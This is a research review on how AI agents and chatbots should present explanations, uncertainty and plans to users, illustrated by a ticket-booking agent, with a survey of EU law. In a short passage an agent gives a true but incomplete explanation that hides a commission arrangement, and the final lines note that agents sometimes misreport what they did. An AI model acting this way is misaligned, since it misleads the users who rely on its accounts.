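Eighteen people each verified two AI-written texts about a person, an event or a scientific topic, as if preparing them for a teammate. They used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, for the other. They could make only five checks per text.

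| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without an error (out of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 min | 28.8 min |
| Correct verdicts on the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note for the teammate (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct verdicts. U-Lens therefore clearly helped people decide where to look, but the study is too small to establish whether it helped them reach the right conclusion. Both displays used the same method to estimate whether a passage was supported, so much of the benefit probably came from the ranking and the explanations.

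The list may also draw attention away from the passages it leaves out. Six participants raised concerns of this kind, and one admitted not reading the unmarked content very carefully. The measures in the table would barely reflect errors the list missed. The researchers also excluded texts with almost no errors. In such texts, most of the listed passages might be false alarms, and the list's advantage over sentence labels could be much smaller.

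### Clarifying questions and less careful checking

Users can easily act on a clarifying question because they usually know the answer, but answering it can also affect how carefully they check the response that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers.

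Each person received three recommendations, of which one met every requirement and the other two each failed to meet one requirement. For example, if a person who needed a lock within a week said they preferred to install it themselves, the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
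| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The gap between acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so questions hardly changed how well people told good recommendations from bad. Questions did make people more willing to accept recommendations overall. Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people's wishes better. The share of recommendations that people asked to change because of personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent.

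People were more likely to miss faults in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with a fault there, compared with 43 per cent when the fault was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people considered the matter settled once they had answered a question about it. They may instead have looked less closely at text that visibly followed their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

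The researchers fixed the number of faulty recommendations in advance, so the system's questions could not reduce it. In real use, a good question should prevent some mistakes, and that benefit could outweigh the loss of scrutiny. But if the mother tells the agent that an afternoon visit is fine, she may be less likely to notice that it has chosen Sunday afternoon. Zheng and colleagues propose that the system run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked about, since users may check those parts less.

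### Hedges in real conversations

Participants in these experiments had to judge the answers, whereas ordinary users can ignore a hedge and move on. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers in recorded conversations and the user's next message after each one. A language model classified these messages as "checking" (asking for evidence or confirmation), "challenging" (disputing the answer) or "accepting" (carrying on without doing either).

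Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the answers that contained something to check. After adjustment for topic, length, model and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10 per cent higher when an answer expressed uncertainty, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 4 per cent higher. In conversations about technical problems, users checked slightly more but challenged less when an answer expressed uncertainty.

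These differences are closer to the small shifts that Warren and colleagues found with chatbot screenshots than to the huge gaps between phrases in *Relying on the Unreliable*. The opening phrase probably has the most influence when people have little other information. The association may also be weak because uncertain wording is so common. It appeared in 62 per cent of the answers from one chatbot, Grok, so it gives users little help in choosing which answers to check.

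The records do not include web searches or opened links, so users may have checked more than their messages suggest. Models may also hedge more on questions that users already have doubts about, in which case the hedge did not cause the checking. Biswas and Lin also did not assess which answers were wrong, so it is unknown whether users did the extra checking on the answers that needed it.

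## Choosing what to show, to whom and when

The ticket agent's designer has to choose what is worth the mother's attention. If the agent explained every step, announced every action and rated its confidence in every fact, she would have more to read than if she booked the tickets herself.

One rough rule weighs the cost of interrupting her against the loss it might prevent. Interrupting is worthwhile if:

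p × c × L > k

Here p is the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, c is the chance that she notices because of what the agent shows her, L is the loss she avoids, and k is what her time and attention are worth. Suppose the tickets cost £72 and are non-refundable, one such purchase in ten is wrong, and a clear summary would help her catch half of the mistakes. The summary is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 72 = £3.60, which seems more than enough to justify reading a few lines. If she could cancel for a £2 fee, the summary would be worth only 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = £0.10. The rule ignores the correct tickets she might reject, so it overvalues displays that raise many false alarms.

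Whether to show intention, explanation or uncertainty mainly affects c. If the agent has probably misread the user's wishes, she needs to see its next action so she can compare it with what she wants. If the doubt is about a fact, such as whether a reseller's tickets are valid, she needs to see the doubt and have some way to resolve it. An explanation is most useful when it would change what she does next or give her grounds to object.

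### Microsoft's and Google's guidelines

Few designers calculate any of this, and many work from published guidelines. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Microsoft condensed 168 recommendations from products, articles and research into 20 guidelines. Team members tried these on 13 products and cut the list to 18. Then 49 practitioners looked for examples in 20 popular products and found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of the guidelines that had confused people.

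The guidelines follow the stages of using a product. At the start, the product should make clear what it can do and how well. When it may be wrong, it should offer options if the user's goal is unclear, and "make clear why the system did what it did". The products broke that last guideline more often than most others.

This process tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, but not whether following them helps users. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. They ran a separate survey for each guideline, with 1,300 online participants in all. Participants read about two fictional products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. Of the 65 people in the survey on explanations, 64 preferred a spreadsheet program that explained its suggested charts.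 In another survey, 94 per cent preferred a word processor that offered several completions when it was unsure.

The survey on making clear how well a system works failed. One product introduced its suggestions as designs "you might like" and the other as designs "you will like". Over a third of the participants saw no difference, and another third noticed the wording but did not connect it with how well the product worked. A single hedging word is apparently not enough to show users how well a system works, although the original paper lists a very similar phrase, "we think you'll like", as an example of following this guideline.

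These were opinions about imagined products, so they can't show whether people would make better decisions. Explanations also raised trust more when the product was described as less reliable, which is the opposite of what appropriate reliance requires, though the difference was tiny. Microsoft still calls the guidelines "evidence-based best practices" on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page. That fairly describes their origin, but the evidence that explanations improve decisions is much weaker than the evidence that people like them.

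The *Explainability + Trust* chapter of Google's People + AI Guidebook recommends partial explanations, which leave out whatever is unknown, too complex or of no use to the user. It also advises explaining more when more is at stake. A navigation app need not explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it could warn someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. The chapter advises against showing differences in confidence that wouldn't affect a decision, such as 85.8 versus 87 per cent.

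The guidebook draws on published research and on dozens of internal user studies whose details Google keeps private, so outsiders often can't tell which advice is based on an experiment. Its warning that people may misread confidence figures agrees with the experiments on chatbot labels. Its suggestions for testing a display are less convincing. The sample questions cover how much users trust a recommendation, what would increase that trust and how satisfied they are with the explanation. None requires users to judge whether a recommendation is right, so a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation could pass the test.

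### Timing, detail and adjustment

Information that could change an action has to arrive before the action. An explanation given afterwards can still help someone contest a decision or learn what the system tends to get wrong.

Google recommends giving explanations in response to a user's action, because people then connect cause and effect more easily. This advice suits a recommendation app better than an agent that works alone for ten minutes. Jang and Sundar suggest that agents present their planned steps before starting and report uncertainty during or after the work, since some uncertainty arises only once the agent has started. They also point out that a warning is of little use if the user can't respond to it. In the version of ChatGPT's agent mode they describe, users could pause the agent or take over its browser, but couldn't give it a new instruction while it worked.

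Detail on demand, which designers also call progressive disclosure, means showing a short version first and more to anyone who asks. It saves attention, but many people never ask. In the experiment with the fictional AI called Theta, most participants never opened a source. The first screen should therefore show that tickets are non-refundable, while the list of pages the agent visited can go behind a link.

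Jang and Sundar would also let users choose which explanations they see and when. They cite an experiment in which people who could customise the tone and length of a chatbot's answers felt more in control and were more satisfied. This does not show that people choose the information they need, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that protected them best. A sensible compromise is to let users adjust the amount of detail but always require confirmation before an irreversible payment.

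### What nurses looked at

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested explanations and uncertainty information with people who might use them at work. Their prototype forecast a ward's workload and staff absences and suggested changes to the shift plan. Sixteen hospital employees, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used several versions while wearing eye-tracking glasses and thinking aloud.

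In one part, they decided whether to accept six suggestions, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". The reasons changed where people looked but not what they did:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted (average, out of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
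| Confidence in the decision (average, 1–7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons reassured people and replaced some of their own checking. That is possible, but any text added to a screen will draw some viewing time, and people still spent most of their time on the plan. The study also did not measure whether people accepted the right suggestions.

In the other part, the width of a shaded band around each forecast showed its uncertainty. Many participants looked instead for the band's highest or lowest point, even with a note explaining how to read it. Participants identified the days that needed action almost perfectly but did badly when asked which days were most or least uncertain. Average confidence fell from 5.00 without the bands to 3.94 with them. It was 4.44 in a third version, which added how the previous month's forecasts had turned out, but this did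 not differ significantly from either of the others. Lower confidence might be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not if people have misread the forecast. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, and another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

Three participants missed the reasons, and a few found them too wordy. Rollwagen and colleagues therefore recommend a brief, prominent reason inside the shift plan, where the planner makes the decision, with more detail on request. They also suggest replacing the bands with a plain warning and a proposed response. These ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them, and 16 people would be too few to settle whether they work.

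### Showing the seams

Seamful design deliberately shows users some of the places where a system is weak or its parts fit together badly, whereas many products hide their complexity so that they feel effortless to use. Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl set out the idea in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), when wireless coverage was patchy. Chalmers and colleagues later built *Treasure*, a mobile game in which players picked up virtual coins outside network coverage and had to return to it to bank them. Players could learn where the gaps in coverage were and use them in the game.

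*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to AI, defining a seam as a mismatch between what developers assumed and how people use a system. Suppose a bank trained its loan model mostly on salaried customers. When the clerk opens the plumber's application, a seamful display could show her that the training data contained few self-employed people. This would help her see where her own judgement is most needed, though it wouldn't explain the model's recommendation.

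In an example from Google, a running app could tell evening runners to be careful or that its routes don't account for street lighting. Runners learn what to check only from the second warning.

The argument for hiding complexity is also strong. Google points out that describing how a phone camera adjusts to the light would only distract the photographer, and Zhang and Hußmann made a similar point about car brakes. Every system has many weaknesses, most of which will never affect a given user. The bands in the nurse study showed a real weakness of the forecasts, but they confused the people they were meant to help.

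A designer could reveal a seam when it may affect the decision at hand and the user knows, or can find out, something the system doesn't know. The self-employed applicant and the unlit path both meet this test. The evidence for seamful AI is still limited. Ehsan and colleagues ran a design exercise with 43 practitioners and users. It helped the participants anticipate harms and decide which seams to reveal, but the researchers did not test whether people using the resulting displays made fewer mistakes.

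### Explanations that serve the provider

Suppose the ticket agent searches only resellers that pay its provider a commission. The explanation "I chose this seller because it had the earliest slot under £75" might be true but would leave out this restriction. It would then help the provider sell tickets while appearing to help the mother choose.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues warned of this conflict in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (2019). Dark patterns, now often called deceptive patterns, are interface designs that steer people into choices against their interests. Chromik and colleagues adapted known types to explanations. A company could bury an explanation under several layers of menus, overwhelm people with detail, use the explanation as advertising, or demand more personal data before giving one. The paper reasons by analogy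 and does not measure how often companies misuse explanations in these ways.

Explanations can also cause unintended harm. Ehsan and Riedl call such cases pitfalls in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021). In their main example, people watched robots that explained themselves in different ways. One robot showed only the numbers its program had calculated for its possible actions, without explaining them. People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than they should have. Those without an AI background tended to see numbers as a sign of intelligence, while those with one thought they might be able to use the numbers even when they couldn't interpret them.

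Deliberate and unintentional deception need different remedies. Rules against deception can deter a provider that hides its commission, but they won't help a well-meaning designer who doesn't know that a column of numbers will mislead people. That designer needs to test the display with users. Rollwagen and colleagues note that a nurse-scheduling system could also mislead people unintentionally if its explanations make an unfair rota seem fair.

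Disclosing the commission is a weak safeguard on its own. The provider could also rerun the search without the commission and check whether the agent still picks the same seller. An auditor could repeat this test, which the mother has no way to do herself.

### What European law requires

European law gives designers less choice about what to show when a decision seriously affects someone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked the credit agency for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

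The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The right to an explanation exists so that people can understand a decision and challenge it, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A refused loan applicant couldn't use an accurate list of ten million weights to check whether the bank had the wrong income or to argue that counting her postcode was unfair.

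The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual such as "If you had owed £7,000, we would have approved the loan." The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the system did. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

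The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank can't necessarily avoid the duty by having a clerk pass on the refusal.

The EU's AI Act adds duties towards different people, and an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed the dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed most of the duties in Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The stand-alone group includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The table shows what this means for a bank's loan model in December 2026.

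| Provision | Who must be able to understand what | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The applicant: how the system used her data to reach the result | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank: how to interpret and use the output, and the system's accuracy and limits | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system: its limits, the risk of relying on it too much, and how to override or stop it | No, from 2 December 2027 |
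| AI Act, Article 50 | People dealing with a chatbot: that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant: the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Probably, but open to dispute |

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and White & Case say the postponement is limited to Chapter III. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those are in Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. The right will matter most where a person makes the decision with a model's help, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

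Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. None of these notices explains a decision. The ticket agent must make clear that it is an AI system, but because booking museum tickets is not a high-risk use, the designer decides nearly everything else about its display.

### The ticket agent, moment by moment

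The table sets out one possible design for the mother's request for four tickets on Saturday morning.

| Moment | Show | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the request | One question: if the morning is full, would she prefer another time or another day? | Questions with a safe default, such as email or app delivery |
| The agent searches | A message only if it gets stuck or has to change the plan, with a box for new instructions | A running list of every page and click |
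| It is about to pay | Day, time, seller, price and refund terms; which of her wishes the tickets don't meet; what it assumed; the next-best option; any commission | An overall confidence percentage, or a paragraph arguing for its choice |
| It has paid | The seller's own confirmation, and which personal details it passed on | Its reasoning trace |

Only she can answer the opening question. But in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to miss faults in the matters an assistant had asked them about. So if she says another time is fine, the agent should use ordinary software to compare the ticket's date with the date she gave, rather than rely on her to notice a Sunday date. The experiment supports the concern, but nobody has tested this safeguard.

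The evidence for staying quiet during the search is mainly observational. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their agents for long, and people using Magentic-UI wanted to leave and come back. The agent can reasonably stay quiet here because searching commits her to nothing. If it had to give a reseller the children's names just to see prices, it should ask her first.

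The payment screen matters most, and there is direct experimental support for describing the agent's choice exactly. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, an exact description of the chosen piece helped people reject wrong moves. Similarly, "Saturday, 12:30, from reseller A, £72, no refunds" lets the mother compare the agent's choice with her request. Showing reseller B's 11:00 tickets for £75 beside it would let her decide whether a morning visit is worth another £3. The support for showing alternatives is weaker, because Li and colleagues' finding that people like having options concerns preferences and comes from a different task.

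The doubt about the reseller needs its own line. "I could not confirm that the museum accepts these tickets" is better than "70% confident", because she then knows what the problem is and can ring the museum. If the agent did find confirmation, the screen should quote the sentence as well as link to the page, since many people won't open a link. Quoting the sentence is an inference from those findings, as no experiment described here compared it with a link alone. In the Magentic-UI study, people missed as many wrong answers with a list of requirements with green ticks as without one, although such a list would look more thorough.

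After the payment, the seller's confirmation is better evidence than the agent's summary, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. The agent's full record should stay available in case of a dispute, but otherwise the mother needs only the tickets and the arrival time.
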